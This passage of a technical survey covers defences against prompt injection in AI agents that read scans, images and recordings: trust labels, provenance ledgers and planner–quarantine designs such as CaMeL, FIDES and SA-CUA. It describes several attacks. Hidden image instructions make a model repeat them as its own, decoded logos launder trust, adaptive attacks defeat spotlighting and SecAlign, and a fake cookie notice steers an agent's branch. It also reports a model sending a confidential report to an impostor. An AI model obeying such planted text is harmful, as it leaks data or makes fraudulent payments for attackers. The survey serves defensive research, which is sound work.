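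*y*<sub>2</sub> = θ(*x*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *y*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *x*<sub>2</sub>)

Here θ is the model, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the user's first message with the altered picture, *y*<sub>1</sub> is the model's first reply, *x*<sub>2</sub> is the user's next message and ‖ joins them. Because *y*<sub>1</sub> contains the instruction, the model reads the instruction as text when it writes *y*<sub>2</sub> and every later reply while *y*<sub>1</sub> stays in the history. AudioHijack similarly depends on a model continuing from words that the attacker made it write.

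Bagdasaryan and colleagues found two ways to make the model follow the instruction. The model's first reply could imitate the marker that opens a user's turn, making the instruction seem to come from the user. An application can block this by removing such markers from the output. The reply could also present the instruction as something the model had decided to do, which leaves no marker to remove.

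When the model repeats the instruction, the instruction also rises in the instruction hierarchy. In a fetched picture, it would start at the lowest level. Once the model repeats it in a reply, software that assigns roles by who produced the text will move it up a level, even though it still comes from the stranger who made the picture.

The 2023 experiments were a proof of concept. The researchers needed full access to the models, set no limit on how much they changed the pictures, and gave examples instead of success rates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the instruction appeared in the first reply, where the user could read it. This visibility gives less protection in an agent, which may write captions and notes for its own later use that nobody else reads.

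## Carrying source and trust labels through conversion

Software that labels text by the component that wrote it gives extra authority to a repeated instruction or a caption manipulated by an attacker. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s, instead labels a result by its inputs. A caption of a stranger's photograph is then as untrusted as the photograph, whichever program wrote the caption.

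### The rule for combining labels

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put every piece of data in a security class and defined an operator, ⊕, that gives the class of anything computed from two pieces. If ℓ(*a*) is the class of *a*, a result computed from several inputs has the class

ℓ(*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>)) = ℓ(*a*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(*a*<sub>n</sub>)

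The operator is the same for every function *f*, so a developer can apply the rule to an OCR program or a language model without knowing how either works inside.

Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, where a report that combines a public file with a secret one must be secret. Biba's report on integrity, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), dealt with how far a system can rely on its data. For integrity the direction is reversed, because one unreliable input makes the result unreliable. If higher numbers mean more trust, the rule for an output *y* is

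ℓ(*y*) = min(ℓ(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, ℓ(*x*<sub>n</sub>))

The converter counts as one of the inputs, so a badly maintained OCR program can lower the trust label of a good scan. If the scan itself is bad, even an excellent program can't raise its label.

Data can also influence a result without appearing in it. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. Anyone who later checks *b* learns something about *a*, even if the program never changed *b*. Similarly, an accounts agent might read "Approved" on an invoice and then make a payment using an amount and an account number from the company's own records. None of the invoice's words are in the payment order, but the invoice caused the payment. To cover such cases, the rule needs a label for whatever led to the step, usually written pc, for "program counter":

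ℓ(*y*) = min(ℓ(pc), ℓ(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, ℓ(*x*<sub>n</sub>))

*SPA* (2026) applies this formula to agents that write a plan first and send untrusted material to a separate language model without tools. That model's output takes the lowest trust label among its inputs and the step's context, so an attacker can't raise the trust label of text by passing it through the model.

Only endorsement, a deliberate and checked decision, may raise a label. A converter that returns a bare string breaks this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose outside images have label 0 and user messages have label 2. The OCR program reads an outside image and returns a string with no label, and the application pastes the string into the user's message:

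ℓ(image) = 0 → ℓ(string) = none → ℓ(message) = 2

The rule requires 0 at the end. The application has in effect endorsed every word in the image, although nobody checked them or decided to trust them. An application needs some default for handling unlabelled text, and that default is a security policy even if the developer never thought of it as one. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted is safer but blocks more legitimate work.

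### One label for the invoice or one for each span

Suppose the accounts agent uses three trust levels: 2 for the user's instructions, 1 for data the company has checked, and 0 for outside material. A payment needs an instruction at level 2, and an amount and account number at level 1 or higher. The manager asks the agent to pay the scanned invoice from the supplier's email.

If the application gives the document a single label, all the OCR text has label 0. The agent is allowed to summarise the invoice, file it or tell the manager the total, but not to pay it, because the amount comes from untrusted text. A clerk could endorse the document, but that would raise the label of everything on the page, including the sentence in 4-point type with the new bank details.

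The application could instead label each span of text, using the boxes in the OCR record to keep the spans apart. All four spans still start at 0, because the supplier sent the whole page. Finer labels let the company check and endorse one value at a time, though they don't make any of the text more trustworthy.

| Text span | First label | Result of the company's check | Label for this payment |
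|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice 2291" | 0 | Not yet paid, and matches an open order | 1 |
| "Total due 4,180.00" | 0 | Matches the amount of the order | 1 |
| "Approved" | 0 | No record of an approval | 0 |
| New bank details | 0 | Differ from the account on file | 0 |

The agent can now pay 4,180.00 to the account on file, but not to the new one. If the supplier really has changed banks, someone at the company can phone a known number and then endorse the new details.

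This works only if ordinary software takes the amount and account number directly from the checked values. If a language model reads the whole page and writes the payment order, the order has label 0 because the model's inputs included untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls label propagation through language models an open problem. It argues that, for now, a developer can only assume that the output has all the labels of the inputs. Planners that enforce labels therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

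Span labels are also harder to use when a native model receives the page as an image, because a vision encoder can spread a printed command across its encoding of the whole page. For agents that work from screenshots, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the application can match screen positions to the web page's structure or the operating system's record of its windows to find out which site or program drew each area. Otherwise, it has to treat the whole screen as untrusted. The application needs to save the positions early, because an agent usually can't retake an old screenshot, and many agents replace old screenshots with text summaries that don't keep the positions.

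In a voice recording, one speaker's turn is the equivalent of a span. The manager's turns might have label 2 and the visitor's label 0, but diarisation software sometimes attributes words to the wrong person. Where voices overlap or the software is unsure, the rule gives the turn the lowest label of anyone who might have spoken. Almost all of a noisy meeting could therefore be labelled 0.

### Where the first label comes from

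Propagation copies labels without correcting them, so if the application chooses the wrong first label, every copy will be wrong too. The easiest evidence to use is the channel through which the file arrived, such as an outside mailbox, a company scanner or the user's microphone, because the application already knows it. But the channel doesn't identify the author. A verified email domain or meeting account is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show who wrote an attachment or who was speaking.

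The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records that can provide evidence about the image, video or audio file they are attached to. A credential can identify the camera or program that made the file and list later edits. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so software can detect changes that the record doesn't list.

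Conversion breaks this link because the signature covers the image, not the text that OCR extracts from it. The application has to check the credential before conversion and copy the result into the text's label. A missing credential proves little, since most files have none and many programs remove them. Even a valid credential on a photographed invoice shows only that a particular camera took the picture, not who wrote the words on the paper.

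A recording can be authentic without being an authorised command. Suppose the supplier's representative sends a signed voice message asking the company to pay into a new account. The signature and voice are genuine, but the representative has no authority over the company's payments. A genuine recording of the manager can also mislead if someone attaches last month's approval to a new invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed software documentation. Authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness, so it "must not automatically confer trust". A proven origin may justify a higher trust label, but only if a separate policy states what that source may do.

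Developers can also add four hints about a tool's behaviour under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the hints cover whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether it is safe to call again with the same inputs, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside entities. The open-world hint matters most for trust labels because it warns that the output may contain a stranger's text. A tool without hints counts as open-world and potentially destructive.

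The hints describe a tool, not an individual result, so a mail tool's hint is the same for a message from the manager and one from a stranger. The problem is clearer with an OCR tool that runs on the company's own computer and contacts nobody. It seems to be a closed-world tool, and the blog recommends marking such tools as closed-world, but the scan it reads may have come from anywhere. An application that relied on the hint would trust the text, whereas one that followed the propagation rule would give the text the scan's label.

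A server can also misrepresent a tool, so the standard tells applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. As of March 2026, GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, and a working group planned to discuss whether annotations should apply to individual responses. Labels on responses would suit converted files much better than labels on tools, if the server had a record of where each file came from.

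### Labelling at the moment of decoding

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) present a system for MCP that attaches a label as soon as a tool decodes a file. The system is meant to stop what they call cross-modal trust laundering. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature, either through small changes to the image or in the file's metadata. Email filters that scan text don't detect it. Later, an agent that summarises the inbox sends the logo to a tool that extracts the instruction, and passes the result to other agents. Those agents receive it as ordinary output from another agent, with nothing to connect it to the sender of the email.

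The versions that hide instructions by altering the image need a matching decoder, which an ordinary email summariser is unlikely to have. Yocam and colleagues include them as a harder test. Metadata readers and OCR are common, so instructions in metadata or printed text are the more realistic threat.

The defence is a layer of software between the agents and their tools. A developer gives it one list of decode tools, such as OCR programs and metadata readers, and another of critical tools, such as those for sending email or making payments. Each time a tool returns something, the layer creates a record

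*r* = (*p*, *t*, τ, π, δ, σ)

Here *p* is the content, *t* is the tool, τ is the trust label, π describes the provenance, δ lists the earlier records that the tool used as inputs, and σ is a signature. The label is Untrusted if the tool is on the decode list or if any of its inputs was Untrusted. This is the minimum rule with two levels, except that decoding always produces the lower one. The layer then signs the record:

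σ = HMAC<sub>k</sub>(*p* ‖ *t* ‖ τ ‖ π ‖ δ)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code from data and a secret key, *k*. Only the layer has the key, so an agent that changes the text or the label can't produce a matching code. The layer also keeps a ledger of all the records and a list of the untrusted decoded items that have entered each agent's context.

When an agent asks to use a critical tool, the layer traces the request's inputs back through the ledger and checks every signature. It blocks the request if any record is untrusted, altered or missing. It also blocks the request if an untrusted item has entered the agent's context and nobody has cleared it, even if none of the inputs came from that item. This second rule covers cases such as an invoice that causes the agent to make a payment but supplies none of the payment's details.

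The researchers showed why the layer needs its own ledger. In their test, a compromised agent followed a hidden instruction and requested an export of secret data, attaching a genuine Trusted record from an unrelated tool. A version that checked only the attached record allowed the export. The full version blocked it because the ledger showed that decoded text had entered the context. Signatures protect against a different attack, in which an agent forges a label and sends it to another computer that has no access to the ledger. Without signatures, that computer accepted the forged label.

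The main test used 24 payloads, one for each combination of three ways of hiding text in an image and eight ways of disguising the wording. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. A keyword filter and a pattern-matching filter each let through 62.5 per cent of the attacks, and the new system let through none. A simpler tracker, which labelled decoded text but didn't sign the labels, also blocked every attack.

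The result of zero follows almost directly from the design, because the layer blocks every critical request after a decode, whatever the text contains. The tests therefore show that the software follows its rules. They are weaker evidence about real systems, because they used one logo and a model with only half a billion parameters in an email pipeline built for the test.

Signing and checking a record took about 17 microseconds, or 0.16 per cent of the time a typical decoding call takes. Tracing a request's history took 0.07 milliseconds for a chain of 10 records and 6.6 milliseconds for 1,000, so even very long histories add little delay compared with the time a model takes to write a reply.

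The main drawback is that the system can block legitimate work. The researchers tried three legitimate tasks, and the system wrongly blocked one, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read by OCR. They then added "trusted promotion", which lets a person or a policy endorse a particular value, with the layer logging the decision. All three tasks then succeeded, and an attack from the same decoded source remained blocked. Three tasks are too few to show how often employees would have to approve values.

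Labels apply to whole tool results, so the system can't trust one part of a decoded text and distrust the rest. To use the system for the scanned invoice, a developer would need a tool that returned the invoice number, the total and the bank details as separate results. Otherwise, marking the OCR output as trusted would also mark the sentence in 4-point type as trusted.

A larger weakness is that any tool missing from the decode list returns Trusted text, unless one of its inputs was already untrusted. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, the attack succeeded. Their examples of decode tools don't include speech recognition or captioning, so a developer would have to add both. Under the published rule, a tool that fetches plain text from a stranger's web page would also return Trusted text unless the developer listed it. The system therefore also needs ordinary labels for outside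 text, and a default of Untrusted would be safer.

The layer protects actions but not summaries, so a hidden instruction could still distort the summary a manager reads before making a payment by hand.

### A ledger of trust scores

In *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025) proposed a provenance ledger that stores the format, source type, trust score, position and a short content hash for each span of text or patch of an image. The ledger also records how these pieces influence one another as they pass between agents. The design covers only text and images, not voice recordings.

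A text checker splits the input into spans and uses a classifier to look for injected instructions. An image checker runs OCR, reads the metadata and checks each patch for anomalies. Both convert their findings into trust scores, then remove or blur the pieces with the lowest scores. Before the main model runs, an attention mask reduces how much the model can draw on low-trust pieces. A final checker estimates how much those pieces influenced the reply and triggers a new reply if they influenced it too much.

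The ledger records the source, but the published procedure computes the score from what the detectors find in the content. The score is therefore a guess about whether text looks like an attack, not a label based on who wrote it. The new bank details on the invoice might well receive a high score because they contain no odd command, while a harmless note from the manager might receive a low one because it resembles an instruction.

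Syed and colleagues report that the system detected 94 per cent of attacks, compared with 52 per cent for keyword filtering and 66 per cent for a model with extra safety training. The measured influence of low-trust content on the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a single vision-language model without the ledger.

These results are hard to interpret because the evaluation doesn't name a dataset or give the number of attacks. It includes no adaptive attacks and doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the measure of influence. They list GPT-4o-mini, used through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't let developers change the model's attention, so the mask could work only with the open models. The list of fields is a useful starting point for a provenance record, but the reported numbers are weak evidence that the defence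 works.

### Following labels through paraphrase and summary

A label that is correct at conversion can still be lost later. If an agent reads an invoice and writes "supplier has new bank details" in its notes, software can't match the note to a sentence in the invoice. Two systems published in 2026 deal with this problem in different ways, but neither has a separate step for labelling converted images or recordings.

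*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which labels the results of tools that may return outside text. A developer could include an OCR tool among these. But if the application runs OCR before the agent starts and pastes the text into the user's message, there is no tool result to label. The study excludes attacks through images.

NeuroTaint looks for traces of labelled text in later requests to sensitive tools. It adds a unique marker to each source and checks whether the marker reappears, then looks for shared wording. It then uses an embedding model to compare the request's meaning with that of the whole source and of short sections of it, so that it can detect a single planted sentence in a long page. If it finds no match, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same request had a neutral placeholder replaced the source.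 This last test is for cases where a source influences a request without supplying any of the request's content.

NeuroTaint also saves labels with an agent's stored memories. In one example, an agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later. The label returns with the saved text, so NeuroTaint can connect the report to the original document.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they designed themselves, half of which contained a flow from an outside source to a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the flows, and 92.1 per cent of its alerts were correct. However, it examines the agent's log after the agent has acted, so it can help explain a fraudulent payment but can't stop one. Its neutral-placeholder test also relies on a language model, which can make mistakes.

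*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) copies labels along the recorded links between agents instead of searching for similar text, so a rewritten or summarised message gets the labels of the original however much the wording has changed. Only a specific release rule can remove a label, when the system is holding an irreversible action for a final check.

SafeFlow's labels start from the user's request and from retrieved material. Most of them describe risks, such as access to a password or an outgoing message, rather than who wrote the text. The system sorts tool use into retrieving, writing, sending, executing and controlling, but has no category for converting a file. Text from a scan would therefore get the right labels only if the application recorded the scan as retrieved material and the OCR step as a link between the scan and the text.

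On four sets of harmful tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent. The agents completed 90.6 per cent of harmless tasks, down from about 95 per cent without the defence. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose to 22.8 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from passing labels between agents. Adaptive attacks designed to hide or split the evidence succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time.

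The system propagates labels by fixed rules, but a language model assigns the first labels and reconstructs some of the context. An attack can succeed if that model overlooks a risk or the application fails to record a link. The system also adds delay because its final checks cover the whole workflow. On harmful tasks, it added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

### Label creep and graded labels

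If labels can only fall, they tend to end up at the bottom. *APPA* (2026), another system for controlling information flow in agents, expresses this as

*L*<sub>*i*+1</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the label of the agent's work after step *i*. Suppose the accounts agent reads one supplier's email at nine in the morning. Everything it writes for the rest of the day has label 0 if the email stays in its context, including a note about the manager's own calendar. This is label creep. An agent that mostly handles outside files would soon have almost nothing above 0.

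Better design can slow this down. For example, the company could give each invoice a fresh context, so that one supplier's text doesn't affect the next payment. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to measure how much such choices help. The system's structure correlated strongly (up to 0.96) with how much useful work the labels blocked. The number of agents and how tools were allocated also mattered. But no design fully prevented the loss of useful work, so an application still needs a way to relax labels.

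One method keeps only the labels of inputs that affected the output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind by Siddiqui and colleagues, which estimates each input's influence. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, but dropped a label it should have kept in 3.9 per cent of test episodes. That rate may be acceptable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one failure that involves a payment.

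A graded label records how much each source contributed, not only whether it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests borrowing from quantitative information flow, which measures in bits how much an output reveals about an input. If a summary of a long contract included one sentence from an outside email, it would be labeled mostly internal, and the agent could still use it for routine work.

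The amount of information a source contributes is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An eight-digit account number contains at most log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>8</sup>), or about 27 bits, far less than a page of text. The choice of whether to pay contains only one bit. If an application ignored sources that contributed a small share of the information, an attacker could control the payment through one of those sources.

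The same paper proposes removing or changing an input and measuring how the agent's actions change, much as NeuroTaint does with its placeholder. For the invoice, this would show that the payment's destination depended entirely on one sentence. But the method requires extra model runs, and it could miss a decision that two sources caused together if the application removes only one at a time.

Graded labels could reduce the number of cases that need endorsement, but somebody still has to decide the important ones. People approve requests they don't understand, especially when the requests are frequent. If a clerk is asked to approve 4,180.00 for the account on file, rather than to trust the whole invoice, they only have to check the amount and the account instead of everything on the page.

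## Making agents act on the labels

A trust label on a scanned invoice has no effect unless some part of the agent acts on it. Developers can show the label to the model and train or instruct the model to respect it, or have ordinary software check the label before each tool call.

### Marking untrusted text for the model

The simplest way to show a model the label is to write it into the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In delimiting, the application puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between the symbols. In datamarking, the application also inserts a special token throughout the text, so that every sentence has a marker nearby.

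Both are easy to apply to OCR text or a transcript if the application has kept track of which words came from the converter. In a voice message, the application could mark the visitor's turns but not the manager's, though the marks would be only as accurate as the speaker labels.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a form of datamarking that Google tried on emails, in which the application inserted a token after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the planted command, which made the model less likely to react to them. Summaries were barely worse. But an accounts agent has to copy account numbers exactly, and a mark every eight characters would split most of them, which a test on summaries wouldn't reveal.

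Other methods train the model to respect the boundary. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions part. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) builds its training data from pairs of unrelated examples, each with an instruction *i* and some data *d*. It plants the second instruction and its data at a random position in the first example's data, then teaches the model to prefer one answer over another:

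preferred: *f*(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>)  rejected: *f*(*i*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *f* is the model before this training. Because the model writes both answers itself, the training should change little except how it treats planted instructions. To use either method on an invoice, a developer would put the OCR text in the data part. But the *Meta-SecAlign* recipe plants instructions in text, so it doesn't teach the model about recognition errors, missing layout or words in a picture.

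Another option is to mark the data inside the model. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites a method called ASIDE that separates instructions from data in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. The word "pay" in a transcript would then enter the model as different numbers from "pay" in the user's request. Attackers can't forge this mark by typing it, as they can with a delimiter. The model still has to learn what the difference means, and the application has to classify each word correctly as instruction or data.

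There is little evidence on how well such marks work on converted input. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Qwen still obeyed many commands in OCR transcripts when the document was marked as untrusted. Chen and colleagues had better results with warnings around OCR text, but the attacks in their tests were not adapted to those warnings.

### Attacks designed to beat the marks

Adapting the attack makes a large difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In one attack, a program repeatedly altered the planted text using a language model's suggestions, scored the results and built on the best versions.

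Against spotlighting, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. A different attack program, trained by trial and error, beat StruQ in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas the original method marks the untrusted text, so they may have tested a variant.

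Many of the successful attacks imitated a system message or presented the harmful action as a required step in the user's task. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. When the search program and the participants attempted the same subset of cases, the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

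These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the result of each attempt. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can usually find an attack that works, not that 95 per cent of malicious invoices would succeed. But a fraudster can also practise on a public model before sending anything. The tests used only text.

Newer models are harder to attack. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found in *Language-Based Agent Control* that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 all resisted 105 fixed attacks on AgentDojo's chat tasks without outside enforcement. But they note that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to search for attacks, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

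Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran ten of their harder attacks through Anthropic's interface with safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time by sending a confidential sales report to an impostor whose email address resembled a colleague's. Ten cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, but both failures involved a false address in an otherwise ordinary task, and a model trained to ignore planted commands may not notice such an address.

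### A planner that never reads the email

The alternative is to assume that any model that reads outside text may end up following an attacker's instructions, and to limit what it can do. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A planner chooses the tool calls and sees only trusted content. A quarantined model reads everything else but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, applies this idea strictly. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any model has read outside content. For an invoice, the program might find the supplier's email, run OCR on the attachment, ask the quarantined model for the total and make the payment. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answers in variables that the planner never sees. A planted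 sentence can't add a step because the program is already complete. CaMeL can also check the values in those variables against security rules before a tool uses them. Its main weakness is tasks whose steps depend on a document's contents.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting.

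| Tool call | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Read three emails | The name of a variable that holds them |
| Ask the quarantined model whether they request a meeting, with only true or false allowed | The name of a second variable |
| Open the second variable | "True" |
| Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | The name of a third variable |
| Create an event from the third variable | Confirmation |

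Before the last call, the software checks the labels. The planner has now seen one untrusted value, so a strict rule would block the event. To avoid this, FIDES labels each value with its type as well as its trust level, and ranks the types by how much information they can carry:

true or false ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A rule can then accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. Whoever wrote the email can cause a bogus event or give it the wrong date, but can't make the planner forward the inbox. Rules can also treat each part of a call differently, for example by requiring a message to have a trusted recipient but allowing it to contain untrusted text.

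This scheme can handle a scan or voice message if the conversion runs as a tool and its output keeps the original file's label. The OCR text then goes into a variable, just as the emails did. But Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted by default. If the application runs OCR first and pastes the result into the user's message, the planner will treat the planted sentence as part of the request, and the later label checks will pass.

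In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded once the software enforced the rules. The rules achieved that without hidden variables, but the variables let the agent finish more work. With the rules on, the ordinary agent completed 37.5 per cent of banking tasks and 20.0 per cent of chat tasks, while FIDES completed 52.5 and 47.6 per cent. With no defence, the ordinary agent completed 98.8 and 93.3 per cent. Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The version tested did not enforce answer types, so these figures don't measure the effect of typed answers.

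That test used a fixed set of attacks, but the protection shouldn't depend on their wording. In a system built by Zhou and colleagues, the agent writes short programs, and software rejects any program that contains actions the developer hasn't allowed. Once part of the agent reads outside data, it keeps only the authority of that data's source. To test these rules, the researchers changed the system so that any part that read a planted instruction would carry it out. None of the 735 attacks on each of four models succeeded with the rules on, while up to 42 per cent succeeded with them off.

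All those tasks used text, but a test that starts with the reader already fooled should give the same result whether the planted words came from a chat message, a scan or a recording, as long as the converted text has the right label. Under attack, the rules again reduced the number of ordinary tasks that Opus 4.7 completed, from 523 to 351 out of 735.

### Screens that mix trusted and untrusted content

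An agent that works from screenshots can't hide one field of an email and keep another, because a single image contains the application's buttons, a stranger's message and perhaps a scanned page. The effect of a click also depends on what is under the pointer.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for every screen that might appear. The average plan was 213 lines long with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. In one attack, an advert imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers call this branch steering, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably stop it.

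Nikolić and colleagues hide the untrusted parts of a web page behind labelled placeholders before the page reaches the planner. On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks as without the defence, and strengthened versions of attacks from an existing benchmark all failed. But the method works only in a browser, and its strict guarantee requires every part of the page to be labelled correctly. In the main tests, the researchers assumed site owners would supply those labels.

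SA-CUA, the system built by Seip and colleagues, hides everything by default and reveals only what a rule marks as trusted. It uses the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen elements that screen readers for blind people also use, so it works in desktop programs as well as browsers. A region counts as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays.

A language model proposes rules for which parts of each site or program to trust. It sees the structure of the page, but with every piece of text replaced by its length, so nothing written on the page can persuade it to trust the page. A later check reads the text, but it can only remove trust. At run time, ordinary software applies the rules and blacks out the parts of the screenshot that aren't trusted. The planner can't click or type in the blacked-out areas.

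To get hidden information, the planner queries a quarantined model that has access to the whole screen. The planner must specify the type of answer, such as a date or an email address, and can't request free text. The answer comes back as a redacted variable, with a name but no visible value. The quarantined model is a conversion stage because it turns part of a picture into text. The trust label survives this conversion because the software attaches it before the planner can use the result.

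The planner can pass a redacted value to the user without reading it. To read the value or use it in an action with consequences, the planner needs an endorsement, which SA-CUA tries to obtain without asking anyone. One component works out the expected value from trusted sources, such as the user's request, a contact book or an approved website, without access to the value on the screen. Ordinary code then compares the two. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't make it accept a different value.

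The same method can reveal a hidden part of the screen. In one group of tests, the agent had to collect suppliers' invoices from an inbox and forward them to a colleague in accounts. The inbox also contained a fake invoice from an address that looked much like a real supplier's. At first, all the messages were blacked out. The planner could read the real address in a trusted file of open invoices and ask to reveal messages from exactly that address. SA-CUA would then show the sender's name, but not the message text, on the matching rows so that the planner could click on them, and the fake invoice would stay hidden.

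Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and their own adaptation of the CaMeL version. The table gives results for the model Qwen3.8-27B. The attack rate is the share of tasks in which the attack worked in at least one of three runs, and the other columns give average completion rates. Neither defended agent carried out any attack.

| Type of task | Attacks that worked with no defence (%) | Completed with no defence (%) | Completed with CaMeL version (%) | Completed with SA-CUA (%) |
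|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't need to read the attack | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| Attack mixed with information the agent needs | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Attack replaces a value the agent needs | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Ordinary desktop tasks | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary website tasks | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

SA-CUA kept most of the agent's usefulness in the attack tests but lost almost half of it on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna showed the same pattern. Some of the lost tasks required the agent to act on information it had no trusted way to check. The attack tests suit SA-CUA better because, for the tasks they wrote themselves, the researchers made sure a trusted source could confirm the right value.

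When the researchers removed the endorsement tools and the block on clicks, and let the planner read typed answers directly, only 3.8 per cent of the false-value attacks succeeded. Hiding the text therefore provides most of the protection, at least against these attacks. The attacks covered 185 tasks, so even if none succeeded, the true rate on similar tasks could still be about 1.6 per cent.

Seip and colleagues also checked the rules on 160 labelled screens. SA-CUA exposed none of the untrusted free text, but on web pages it also hid 56 to 77 per cent of the trusted elements. Nikolić and colleagues' automatic labelling hid only about 5 per cent of trusted elements but exposed 37 to 44 per cent of the untrusted free text. Nikolić and colleagues had reported that their labels closely matched human labels on three sites. Seip and colleagues count more content as untrusted, which may explain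 part of the difference.

SA-CUA also trusts some sources that outsiders can add to. For example, it confirms the names of software projects using GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can publish. It doesn't protect secrets either, so the agent could still include confidential information in a public post.

### Lost tasks, extra work and confirmations

The cost of enforcement varies widely between designs. The agents that Nikolić and colleagues tested cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run as undefended ones. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens, or the equivalent of 4.2 times after the provider's discount for repeated text. On computer tasks, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens and a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES uses more because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

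Headline figures for task success can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Foerster and colleagues report that their agent kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the figure was 28 per cent.

Making these systems useful takes a lot of engineering. Foerster and colleagues say it takes about as much effort as other complete computer-use agents. Seip and colleagues had to write separate endorsement methods for different kinds of value. They also had to correct for LibreOffice, an office program that reports its buttons as higher on the screen than they are. Much of this work is specific to screens. A company that processes invoices through an OCR tool can label the tool's output directly.

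The remaining cost is people's time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that strict enforcement can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because many real agents already ask for permission before any important action. They propose measuring how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* requests for human approval:

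TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* requests) / (all tasks)

With *k* = 0, the agent must finish the task without asking for approval. Evaluations usually credit undefended agents with completing tasks that would need several approvals in practice. When those approvals are counted, even basic label checks help, because the agent has to ask only when an action breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, these checks cut approval requests by up to a third without reducing task completion.

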